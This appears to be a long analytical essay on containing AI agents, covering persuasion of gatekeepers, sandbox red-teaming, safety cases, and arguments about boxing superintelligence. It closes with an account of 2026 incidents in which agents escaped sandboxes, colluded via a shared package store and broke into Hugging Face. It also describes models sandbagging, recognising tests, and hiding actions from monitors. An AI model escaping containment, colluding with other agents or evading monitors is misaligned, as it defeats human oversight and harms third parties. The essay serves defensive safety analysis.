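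The setting could bias the results in either direction. A gatekeeper who gave in lost $10 and released nothing, whereas a real one might lose their job or endanger others. But the AI player was only human, and a real system could make many more attempts and learn from each. The role-plays provide good evidence that text alone can sometimes persuade a person to break a commitment made hours earlier, but almost no evidence of how often a trained gatekeeper would do so.

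Persuasive AI is now a concern even without superintelligence. In experiments since the role-plays, language models have changed people's opinions about as well as human persuaders, and sometimes better. But opening a boundary against explicit orders is a much bigger step than changing an opinion, so we cannot infer from these experiments how often gatekeepers would fail.

One defense is to require several people to agree. The proposed Guillotine hypervisor, for example, would relax a restriction only if at least five of its seven administrators agreed. If the AI can persuade each of them with probability 30%, independently of the others, its chance of persuading at least five is about 3%. If the probability is 60%, which was Yudkowsky's success rate, its chance is still 42%. Voting therefore helps much less when each person is easy to persuade, and less still if one argument works on everybody.

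A developer can separate the people who talk to the system from those who can change its access. To gain more access, the system would then have to persuade someone it never speaks to, through a colleague who has to put the request in writing. This also slows down legitimate changes, but a request to open the boundary should rarely be urgent.

### Approval fatigue

With today's agents, human gatekeepers fail mostly because they get tired of being asked. Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and adding a sandbox cut prompts by 84%.

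Suppose a user would see 1,000 prompts without the sandbox, two of them for harmful actions, and 160 with it. If the sandbox removes only prompts for safe actions, both harmful ones remain, and their share rises from one in 500 to one in 80. Each prompt is then more worth reading, whether or not users read it more carefully.

Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to watch where the work is going instead of judging every step. This is a sensible use of limited attention if they notice when the agent goes off course. Anthropic expects this to become harder as agents write more complicated commands and people supervise several agents at once.

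A model can approve some commands in place of a person. Claude Code's automatic approval feature blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands, but it also misses some overeager actions. Anthropic therefore recommends it as an additional layer inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one.

Attackers can also target the person who gives the agent its instructions. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code. It looked like a routine task, but one of its steps sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times. The model's defenses had little to detect, because the request did come from the user.

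Only limits in the agent's environment could have reliably stopped this, either by keeping the credentials out of its reach or by blocking the outgoing request. Someone would have had to set them before the email arrived. It is much easier to decide once that an agent doesn't need the cloud credentials than to spot the one bad step in a page of plausible instructions.

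## Testing the boundary and making the case that it holds

Even when an operator chooses the right limits, the settings in force may differ from the ones the operator intended. On July 29, 2026, Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, reported that it had told models they had no internet access when a misconfiguration had left the test environment online. OpenAI later disclosed that one fictional target in the exercise happened to share its name with a real internet domain. Finding an error like this doesn't take a brilliant attacker, but someone has to check for it before the run starts.

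### Configuration review and known flaws

The easiest check compares the live settings with the design. A reviewer lists every service the sandbox can contact, and everything those services can contact in turn. The reviewer then tries to reach things from inside the sandbox that should be blocked, such as a harmless outside server that the operator owns. If the server answers, the boundary has a hole, even if the settings file looks correct. The reviewer has to repeat this after every change, since an adjustment to the network may open a new hole.

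A few mistakes account for much of what reviewers find. In NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, the chipmaker's security testers describe four that recurred in the agents they managed to exploit over six months:

- people who had no business using the agent could give it instructions;
- the agent's tools let it run any code;
- nothing restricted outgoing traffic;
- passwords and keys lay in plain text where the agent could read them.

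NVIDIA recommends its own sandbox in the same article, but the list can be used without buying anything and is a good start to a reviewer's checklist.

The next check is for known flaws. A scanner compares the versions of the installed software with public lists of vulnerabilities and reports any that need an update. This is quick, and there is no excuse for skipping it, but a scanner finds only flaws that somebody has already published. For example, OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool. According to The Straits Times, the public record of the flaw appeared only after OpenAI reported it, so a scanner that relied on public records could not have detected it before then. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in their source code months earlier, in February 2026, but nobody knew then that it was a security problem, and the developers did not release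 a new version at the time.

### Red-teaming by people and by models

A developer can find unpublished flaws only by authorizing someone to attack the boundary. Human red-teamers are good at guessing where an organization cuts corners, such as by leaving up a temporary connection that an engineer forgot about. Models can read far more code and try far more variations of an attack than people can.

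The testers need to be at least as capable as the system they stand in for. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. If last year's model fails to get out, that doesn't show that the boundary will hold a more capable one.

Even a recent test can give false assurance that a boundary holds. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it hardened and red-teamed its research environments. On September 20 a model in training escaped through a misconfiguration. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the upgrades had proved insufficient. Either the testers missed the error, which calls for better tests, or someone introduced it after they finished, which calls for more frequent tests. OpenAI went on to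 try to improve its tests and run them more often.

### OpenAI's campaign against its own boundary

After the September breach, OpenAI had teams of agents try to reach the live internet, access resources outside their permitted environment, and contact agents they should have been isolated from. The company published the results on October 23.

*ШІ-агенти знову намагалися обійти ізоляцію* (2026), a report on the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA, describes trials of agents running on several models, including the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra Cyber and an internal frontier model. The agents worked in copies of the research infrastructure, with extra monitoring, so that a successful attack would not compromise the real systems. OpenAI gave them the source code, configurations and documents describing possible weaknesses. In some trials they started with full control of the machine that hosts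 the virtual machines, as if the inner defenses had already failed.

These choices make the test harder to pass and more informative. An agent that has the source code doesn't need to work out how the system operates, so its failure is stronger evidence that the boundary holds than the failure of an agent without the code. Starting some agents on the host tests the outer layers even if the inner layer stops every attack. This matters because calculating the combined protection of several layers requires knowing how often each one fails.

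The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's services. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that these weaknesses let agents escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and reported them to the outside maintainers and vendors. It resumed training on October 1, after making these repairs and improving its monitoring and shutdown systems.

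Red-teaming had thus become part of deciding whether training could go on. By November OpenAI was running such attacks continuously. The campaign used hundreds of billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. OpenAI cautioned that this figure shows the scale of the search and has no direct relation to the number of flaws found.

The repairs improved the boundary, but more flaws probably remain, because the agents had found them in almost every one of the connected services, as Business Standard reported. A second campaign of equal effort against the repaired system would give better evidence of whether the boundary holds. If it found nearly as many flaws as the first, the developer should expect a third to do so as well.

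Two teams that search separately can estimate roughly how many flaws remain. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the flaws that the first team found, which suggests that its 15 flaws are about half of the total, so there are about 30. The two lists contain 25 different flaws, so about five remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. For software, the estimate is usually too low because a flaw that is hard for one team to find tends to be hard for the other, particularly if both teams use the same model.

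OpenAI's main reassurance is that its agents found no easy route to the internet that also escaped the monitors, so it depends heavily on how well those monitors work. METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety organizations, had examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026. The Straits Times reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

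### What a clean record proves

A developer may also run many trials and find no breach at all. Let *p* be the chance of a breach in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that *n* of them all pass without a breach is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

For 300 trials, this gives *p* ≈ 0.01, or 1%, which matches the 3/*n* rule of thumb. A higher breach rate would probably have shown up in the trials, but a rate of 1% could have gone undetected. At that rate, the developer could expect about 100 breaches if it then ran the system 10,000 times.

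| Trials without a breach | 95% upper bound per trial | Breaches still compatible with it in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 1,400 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The bound is the highest breach rate that the evidence does not rule out, and the true rate may be far lower. But even 30,000 trials without a breach are compatible with a rate that would give 10,000 runs a 63% chance of at least one breach.

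The table helps in interpreting claims of a perfect record. *Secure Agent Harness Execution*, which presents the security company CrowdStrike's seven layers of control, reports that none of the company's offensive agents has so far escaped its sandbox. The value of that record depends on how capable the agents were and how many serious attempts they made. If they made twenty, the record would still be consistent with an escape rate of one in seven.

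All of this makes the large assumption that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 tasks, each repeated ten times, and repeats of a task nearly always have the same result. The developer then has closer to 30 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1% to almost 10%.

Real use also brings situations that the tests left out. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) separates two such problems when discussing how far a developer can trust a model's behavior. Distribution shift is a difference between the setting in which a system is tested and the one in which people use it. Black swans are rare inputs that make the system misbehave catastrophically. If such an input turns up once in 5,000 runs, a set of 300 trials has about a 6% chance of including it, while 10,000 real runs will contain about two. In the UK AI Security Institute's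 own cyber evaluations, agents misused their internet access in only a small number of runs (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026), so a short trial could well have missed the behavior.

A model may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently. In red-teaming, the developer tells the model to escape and measures whether it can. This reduces the problem because the result depends less on whether the model would try to escape unprompted, but the model could still hold back on purpose.

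Red-team results also need to be read differently from ordinary trials because a breach often has two stages. The first is finding a flaw, which may take thousands of attempts, and the second is using it, which may then work every time. The breach rate per trial mostly measures the first stage. If agents can keep notes between runs or pass messages to one another, one discovery makes every later attempt easy, and 100 breaches could follow in a single afternoon.

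Once a developer repairs the boundary, any earlier clean trials were run on the old version. They still have some value if the repair was small, but a developer who finds a breach on trial 290, patches it and reports "289 clean trials" overstates the evidence by leaving out the breach.

### A safety case based on isolation

Aviation and nuclear power face the same shortage of trials, since nobody can test reactors to destruction thousands of times. Companies in those industries write safety cases. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes these as reports in which a developer argues from evidence, step by step, that a system is safe enough for one particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties the argument to a given context. A safety case for a model in a sealed test cluster therefore doesn't show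 that the same model is safe in a customer's office.

Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments by what they rely on. The developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe anywhere, that control measures prevent it, that the system is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. The case for isolation is a control argument. The developer cautiously assumes that the system will pursue its best available strategy for causing harm, then tries to show that the strategy fails.

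Such a case has to establish two claims. The first is that the developer knows every channel through which the system can affect anything outside. The second is that no unacceptable outcome is reachable through those channels. For a test of hacking ability on an isolated cluster, the outline might look like this:

| Channel | What the developer claims | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Network | No traffic leaves the cluster | Configuration review, and red-teaming from a host that the agents already control |
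| Package store and other services | None has its own route outside | A list of each service's connections, and attacks on every service |
| Logs and test results | The model cannot take over the programs that read them | Isolation of those programs, and tests with malformed data |
| Shared processors | Agents cannot exchange useful messages | Measurements of how much the channel carries, or separate machines |
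| Answers that people read | No reader can change the model's access | Records of who holds which permissions |

The developer can assign a probability of failure to each row of the table and add them up. The sum is an upper limit on the chance that at least one failure occurs, even if the failures are connected. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over the whole period of use. If each of the five channels contributes at most 0.01%, the total is at most 0.05%, which leaves 0.05% for any channel missing from the table.

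Trials alone could hardly support such figures. Keeping the risk from one channel to 0.01% over 10,000 runs means keeping the risk per run to one in 100 million, and showing that would take about 300 million clean trials. The case has to rest mainly on facts about the design, such as that there is no cable or no password worth stealing. Red-teaming then serves as a check on whether those facts are true.

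The weakest part of the case is the possibility that the table omits a channel. In July 2026 OpenAI's package store was a known service, but apparently nobody had treated it as a way out. Testing the listed channels, however thoroughly, doesn't measure the chance that one is missing, and Lampson already doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel. The best available evidence that the table is complete is that capable people and models have searched hard for new channels and recently found none. OpenAI's campaign, by contrast, ended with a long list of findings.

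The second claim can fail even when the first holds. Anthropic knew that Claude Cowork could contact Anthropic's own servers, and a malicious file still caused a user's data to be sent out through that connection.

Clymer and colleagues rate isolation as practical and potentially strong, but as scaling poorly to more capable systems, which seems right. A developer can build an isolated cluster now, without a research breakthrough, and for a weak model with few channels, the argument can be close to conclusive. A stronger model can find channels that its developers missed and do more through the ones they know about, while its users want to connect it to more things. None of the 16 arguments the paper rates gets full marks for all three of practicality, strength and scalability. Monitoring rates better overall than isolation, which is one reason to combine them.

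The paper also recommends that reviewers consider a "risk case", in which someone argues that the system is unsafe, alongside the safety case. This would suit isolation well, because a single unlisted channel would defeat the safety case, and the people who built the boundary are the least likely to think of it. Auditors would then keep checking whether the safety case still holds, and would withdraw approval if new evidence undermined it.

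### What OpenAI asked of safety cases for training

On September 28, 2026, during its second pause, OpenAI proposed safety documentation for frontier training runs. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a full safety case, which the company called an "aspirational north star." OpenAI conceded that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings behavior nobody predicted.

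Under the containment guidelines, developers should repeatedly red-team the sandboxes, the research infrastructure and the outer perimeter, using checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training) as the attackers. A checkpoint saved a few hours ago is well suited to this because it is about as capable as the model still in training. A month later the model may be more capable than that checkpoint, so the developer has to repeat the test with a newer one. The attack is itself dangerous, so OpenAI requires a safety analysis first.

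Other guidelines protect the evidence on which a safety case relies. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI recommends:

- storing records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter afterwards;
- tracking whether models recognize that they are in a test, with thresholds that block further progress;
- hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that reward it, so that training does not teach the model to disguise its reasoning;
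- monitoring runs live, with an alert that reaches a person on call and automatically pauses the run before it does harm.

On alignment, OpenAI wants developers to clean their training data and to penalize models that exploit the test environment instead of solving the task. This also helps containment, because rewarding a model for exploiting its environment gives it practice at breaking out.

These guidelines describe good practice more than an argument that the boundary holds. A developer could follow all of them without listing the channels, setting a limit on acceptable risk or deciding how many unrepaired flaws should stop a run. OpenAI presented them as initial parts of a future safety case and said it was working on a framework. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that the plan would be enough but thought full implementation would put developers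 "miles ahead" of where they stood.

### Scoring sandboxes

Most people who run agents will never write a safety case, but they want to know whether the sandbox they buy is any good. The *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* (AST), published in March 2026, tries to answer that question with a score. It circulates partly as a set of instructions that an AI assistant can use to rate a product.

The scheme divides a sandbox into seven layers: separation from the host, limits on computing resources, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and records of what happened. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4:

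| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement |
| 1 | The confined program can simply ignore the rule |
| 2 | Software enforces the rule, but an operator could change it |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the rule, and nobody can undo it once it applies |
| 4 | The thing to be protected is absent from the sandbox |

In georgebuilds's *agent sandbox taxonomy*, a second score measures how finely the operator can set the control. A 0 means no control, 1 an on/off switch, 2 an allowlist, and 3 separate rules for each resource. Together the scores form a "fingerprint" that buyers can compare. The taxonomy also sets rules for particular threats. For example, a sandbox counts as protected against data theft if its file, network and credential layers all score at least 2.

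The fullest public assessment of the scheme is TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of Coder, a company that sells working environments for programmers and AI agents. He has a commercial interest in the view that sandboxes fail because people build them badly, and in the scheme's advice to combine several products, but his criticisms are still useful. The project has scored 26 products, nearly all from their documentation. It also supplies a program that tests a real sandbox against its claimed scores, and a buyer should ask for the results of that test.

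When he tried to score OpenAI's July environment from public statements, he could not complete the fingerprint because OpenAI had called the environment "highly isolated" without naming the mechanism. He gave the network a 2, which is the pass mark, although it had failed.

Cowork's limits on files, network traffic and passwords would probably have passed the scheme's rule on data theft, yet the data leaked. The score is based on the kind of mechanism at each layer, so it is a poor guide to what an agent can do through an approved destination. A microVM scores 4 for separation from the host, but OpenAI's agents escaped from hardened virtual machines. The scheme also scores a combination of products by taking the best score at each layer, which ignores any opening a product adds, such as a package store with its own internet connection.

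The scores work best as a checklist for the configuration review. A 0 or 1 is a good reason to reject a product, but one with all 4s still needs red-teaming. Coder's chief executive notes that the scheme also has no layer for what happens after containment fails, such as an automatic shutdown or the replacement of stolen keys, and that it rates the quality of the records but not how quickly a warning reaches a person. Two sandboxes with identical fingerprints could therefore differ by days in how long a breach goes unnoticed.

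## Whether a superintelligent system could be contained at all

Red-teaming shows how well a boundary holds against existing models. It cannot directly settle whether any boundary could hold a superintelligence, which was the worry of early writers on AI boxing. Pessimists have argued that containment is mathematically impossible, that a box tight enough to be safe would make the AI useless, and that nobody could test the box in time. Each argument is partly right, but usually supports a weaker conclusion than "superintelligence cannot be contained".

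### The proof from computability

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that total containment is impossible because of limits on what any computer can calculate. The argument starts from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this for every program. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts. The prediction would be wrong, so the procedure cannot exist.

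Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a guard that inspects an AI's program and its input, and lets the program run if and only if it will not harm people. To show that no guard can always get this right, they construct a program called HaltHarm. It takes any other program *T*, with an input, and does two things:

1. It runs *T*.
2. If *T* stops, it harms people.

HaltHarm is a program that runs another program, *T*, and then does harm. If running *T* is itself harmless, HaltHarm does harm exactly when *T* stops. A guard that could always tell whether HaltHarm is dangerous could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Suppose *T* searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. To determine whether HaltHarm is safe, the guard would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unsolved since 1742.

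The proof is valid. As the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER) points out, it applies a much older theorem. Henry Gordon Rice showed in 1953 that no general procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs do. The dispute is over what the result implies for containing an AI, which depends on three premises.

Alfonseca and colleagues' argument that a superintelligence cannot be contained assumes, among other things, that the guard must handle every possible program. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) objects that developers need to understand only the program they have built. Similarly, people have proved Pythagoras's theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this objection by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program, so that guarding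 it means guarding against all of them. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

That answer fits coding agents poorly, because they have to run new programs. But an operator can limit how long each program runs, and can always find out whether a program stops within a billion steps by running it for that many steps in isolation. The logical obstacle appears only when time and memory are unlimited. In practice, a complicated program may still have effects that nobody can foresee, as CSER accepts.

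Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the practical difficulty with busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. When they wrote, nobody knew whether about 40 candidates with only five internal states would ever stop. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024. This supports CSER, because people resolved particular programs even though no general method exists. But it is not very reassuring, because mathematicians needed about sixty years to settle such small programs.

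Another premise is that the guard must allow every harmless run. Without that requirement, a guard can refuse any run it cannot verify as harmless. Many programming tools already work this way, rejecting some correct programs because they cannot verify them. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate checking is possible, but say that at best a small error rate would remain. Those errors can all be refusals of harmless runs, so the theorem does not imply a remaining chance of harm. The guard would still need a precise definition of harm, which nobody has and which Alfonseca and colleagues assume for the sake of argument.

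Isolating a system does not require predicting whether it would cause harm, although the argument's most important premise is that containment does. Someone who removes a computer's network connection does not need to know how the program on it would have used the connection. The proof itself depends on isolation working. HaltHarm behaves as described only if running *T* is harmless, and Alfonseca and colleagues justify that assumption by saying that a Turing machine, the idealized computer in the proof, is isolated from the outside world. They also introduce their problem by supposing that people have contained a superintelligence perfectly and now want to know whether to let it out.

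The theorem is therefore about release. No general procedure can certify which systems are safe to let out, so nobody can rely on one to inspect a contained superintelligence and then release it with confidence. Yampolskiy had already concluded in 2012 that an AI should "never be let out" whatever the circumstances. Neither he nor the theorem gives a mathematical reason to think that containment would fail.

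### A box with nothing coming out

*The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), by the philosopher David Chalmers, considers developing AI inside a sealed simulated world and concludes that a fully leakproof system is impossible or at least pointless. For people to benefit from an AI, or even to observe it, some information has to come out and affect them, which gives the AI some influence on the outside world.

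Chalmers is right that a box with no output is useless. The further claim that no useful box is safe assumes that a superintelligence could turn any influence, however slight, into an escape. That is plausible for a long conversation, given that human players have talked gatekeepers into releasing them, but much less plausible for a single "yes" or "no". A system that can send one bit can only choose between two actions its keepers have already prepared, and they can examine both beforehand. With ten bits there are 1,024 possible responses to examine, and with a page of text there are far too many.

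Some useful answers fit through a very narrow channel because people can check them without trusting the system. If mathematicians ask for a formal proof of a conjecture, for example, a simple program can check it line by line. A proof can be written in many ways, so it could carry a hidden message. To keep such a message from reaching people, the operator could let only the checker read the proof and tell people only whether it passed. If it did, the mathematicians would learn that the conjecture is true while receiving only one bit from the AI, but they would not see the ideas in the proof, which may be what they most wanted.

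Few valuable answers are so easy to check. A clinical trial can show that a drug works but not what it will do to patients in 20 years, and a computer program can pass every test and still do something that nobody tested for. Code also leaves containment when people use it. A comment in Hacker News' *Living Dangerously with Claude*, under the username of the cryptographer Matthew Green, suggests that a sandbox hardly seems enough if an attacker has subverted a coding agent and the owner will later give the code it writes network access without much review.

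Other AI systems may read the answers too. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) discusses agents in separate sandboxes that changed one another's behaviour by leaving instructions in a shared store of software packages. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Green warns that email, Slack or shared documents could replace the store, giving people's personal agents everything needed for a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one machine to the next. Narrow answers therefore help only if their readers, human or AI, cannot do much harm with them. This applies Lampson's rule of transitivity to whoever receives the output.

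Operators can also keep each use short and reset the system afterwards, so that it has less time to look for a way out. They should measure that time in computation, because an AI that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person can do six weeks' worth of human thinking in an hour.

Even studying a boxed system involves a trade-off. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* points out that each new tool for examining an AI's inner workings also opens a channel from the AI to the researchers. If a tool yields knowledge worth *V* and adds a probability *e* of an escape that does harm *H*, it is worth using only when *V* > *eH*. Suppose a tool is worth $10 million and an escape would do $1 trillion of harm. If the tool adds a one-in-a-million chance of escape, its expected cost is $1 million and researchers should use it. With a more persuasive system, the added chance might be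 one in 10,000, which raises the expected cost to $100 million, and they should not. Chalmers's dilemma therefore seems to me to be a matter of degree. The amount of communication worth allowing shrinks as systems become more capable, and at some point it may be too little to justify building the system.

Yampolskiy (2020) surveys the pessimistic literature in *On Controllability of AI*. He considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and concludes that people cannot fully control it and can hope only for "safer AI". He argues that partial safety does not count when humanity's existence is at stake. He is right that nobody has proved control to be possible, but that does not show it to be impossible. Partial safety also seems worth having. A box that cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 5% would be extremely valuable, even though 5% would still be a terrible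 risk.

### No superintelligence to test against

Nobody can test a containment system on a superintelligence before one exists, whereas engineers can load a bridge with more weight than it will ever carry. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit whose founders include cryptographers, says that testing can find failures but cannot show that important classes of problems are absent. Yampolskiy notes that people may get several attempts at controlling weaker systems but only one at the worst case.

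Some parts of a boundary do not need this kind of test. No system can send data through a cable that isn't there, however intelligent it is. Engineers have proved mathematically that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, does what its specification requires. That proof holds against any attacker as long as its assumptions do, but the assumptions are its weak point. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of processor flaws that let programs infer data they should not be able to read, even when the software is correct.

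For everything else, developers can test gradually. They have each new model attack the boundary, then fix the weaknesses it finds and leave a margin of safety before running the next one. This way they only have to move from one model to a slightly better one, not straight from today's chatbots to a superintelligence.

The escapes of 2026 suggest that this method could still uncover many weaknesses. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) endorses a tester's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent with hacking skills. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison also quotes, thought that even a freely available model from 2025 could have managed an escape like OpenAI's with suitable tools, and that people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure. If he is right, the escapes are evidence that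 the sandboxes were weak, and we can learn little from them about how well a good sandbox could work.

Gradual testing depends on three conditions that may not last:

- The steps have to be small. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the AI researcher Paul Christiano expects much faster progress within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research. A margin that was ample for one new model might then be far too small for the next.
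- The model has to try. One that deliberately holds back gives its developers a false picture of the boundary.
- People have to survive the failures and notice them. Otherwise they cannot make the repairs.

Optimists and pessimists disagree about the last condition. In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, the podcaster Liron Shapira debated Zack Korman, a cybersecurity entrepreneur who expects security failures to give people many opportunities to learn and, if necessary, to stop. Shapira expects major qualitative shifts instead. The events of 2026 support Korman only in part, because OpenAI had chances to learn and missed some of them. Green recounts that an OpenAI team saw an agent posting to the agents' message board in late May and did nothing. The company acted in early July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the package store, but it rebuilt the machine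 without patching a flaw that had been public for weeks. Two weeks later the agents had administrator's rights on a research cluster. Korman's argument also depends on the failures being reversible. Gradual testing stops working at the first model that could turn a single escape into a permanent loss of control, because the test that revealed the security flaw would also cause that loss. Nobody knows how to recognize that model in advance, so developers would have to stop well before they reached it.

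### A box made of encryption

If tests cannot show whether a superintelligent system can be contained, mathematics might. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, a 2010 post on LessWrong, Christiano proposed running a dangerous AI under homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. For example, a computer can add an encrypted 2 and an encrypted 3 to produce an encrypted 5 without any of the three numbers being revealed. Craig Gentry had shown a year earlier how to do this for any calculation.

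The operator would encrypt the AI and keep the key on a separate, well-guarded machine. A large computer would run the AI in encrypted form and pass the encrypted result to the guarded machine, which would decrypt only a short answer.

With this encryption, anyone who copied the contents of the large computer would get nothing usable without the key. The computer would also carry out the same sequence of operations whatever the encrypted values were, so the AI could not signal by varying its speed or its use of the processor. Encryption would make many covert channels useless even if nobody had found them.

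Encryption would not prevent the leak that Chalmers had in mind, which is the answer itself. A persuasive message would be just as persuasive after decryption, and the AI could still talk someone into handing over the key. The guarded machine would also have to be free of exploitable flaws. The encryption rests on mathematical problems that experts believe, but have not proved, to be hard, and relying on them is riskier when the possible codebreaker is a superintelligence. Encryption would also hide the AI's reasoning from the people trying to monitor it.

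Encryption would also slow the AI down. If it made a calculation 10,000 times slower, an hour's work would take almost 14 months. An agent that used tools would need the guarded machine to decrypt every request, which would reopen most of the channels the box was supposed to close. A cryptographic box would therefore be useless for a coding assistant. It is best suited to a single hard question with a short, checkable answer, such as whether the AI has found a valid proof.

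### What "cannot be contained" might mean

People who say that a superintelligence cannot be contained may mean that containment eventually fails, that it always fails, or that it is not worth doing. They often argue for one of these claims but conclude another.

There is a good case that containment would eventually fail, because small risks add up over repeated use. Yampolskiy says it is generally agreed that such methods are temporary at best. Still, eventual failure is not mathematically certain. If the chance of escape were 1% in the first year and halved every year after that, the total would never exceed 2%. But this would require the boundary to improve faster than the system's ability to defeat it, year after year, which few people would want to rely on.

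A proof that containment always fails would have to cover even a system that runs once, briefly, and gives a one-bit answer. None of the arguments comes close to proving that. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that isolation works, Chalmers's argument doesn't rule out containment when the channel is very narrow, and because a box can't be tested, people are left uncertain whether it would hold.

Containment may be worth doing even if it eventually fails. If it holds for two years, researchers have two years to study the system, make it safer or decide not to build its successor. James Mickens, one of the designers of the Guillotine hypervisor, told the Harvard Gazette in *When AI goes rogue* (2026) that his group aimed to make sandbox escapes more difficult. That is a reasonable goal even if nobody can make them impossible.

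The stronger reason to doubt containment is that it may encourage people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Suppose a developer would run a dangerous system once without a box, at a 10% risk of disaster. A box cuts the risk to 2% per run, and the developer feels safe enough to run the system ten times. The total risk is then about 18%, which is higher than the risk of the single run without a box. The box would have reduced the total risk if the developer had run the system five times or fewer.

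The time gained by containment is also of little use if everyone uses it to build more capable systems. Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argues in his lectures that developers should probably slow down now, until security, governance and risk management are good enough to let them slow down later, when it matters most. Containment can support such a plan by making each month of delay safer, but it cannot replace the plan, because a developer who keeps making a system more capable also shortens the time that any containment will hold it.

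## What to do when containment fails: the incidents of 2026

A developer needs a plan for when its boundary fails. The plan has seven steps: notice the failure, stop the activity, preserve the records, tell the people affected, find the cause, repair the boundary and decide whether to resume. OpenAI and Anthropic both had to work through these steps in 2026, in some incidents because a model overcame an existing boundary and in others because a misconfiguration had left no boundary in place.

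### The boundary that OpenAI's models overcame

In July 2026, OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could hack. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model never meant for release, which later did most of the damage. To contain them, OpenAI relied on sandboxes that had no direct internet connection and could install software only from an internal package store. It had switched off the safeguards used in the customer versions, and it intended each agent to work alone.

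About 1,200 agents nevertheless exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, as researchers from METR and Redwood Research found in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026) gives the main dates:

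| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reach the internet, and an internal team sees some of this activity |
| June 27 | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run, which on-call staff allow to continue |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over the package store, and shut it down |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resume with a rebuilt store |
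| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19 | A new alert goes off at OpenAI |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, through an automated system that uses a language model to sort security warnings, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agents' last action came on July 13, after the security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. That was about two and a half days after the break-in began. OpenAI's alert came eight days after the break-in began. In between, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer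 asking whether its own data was safe.

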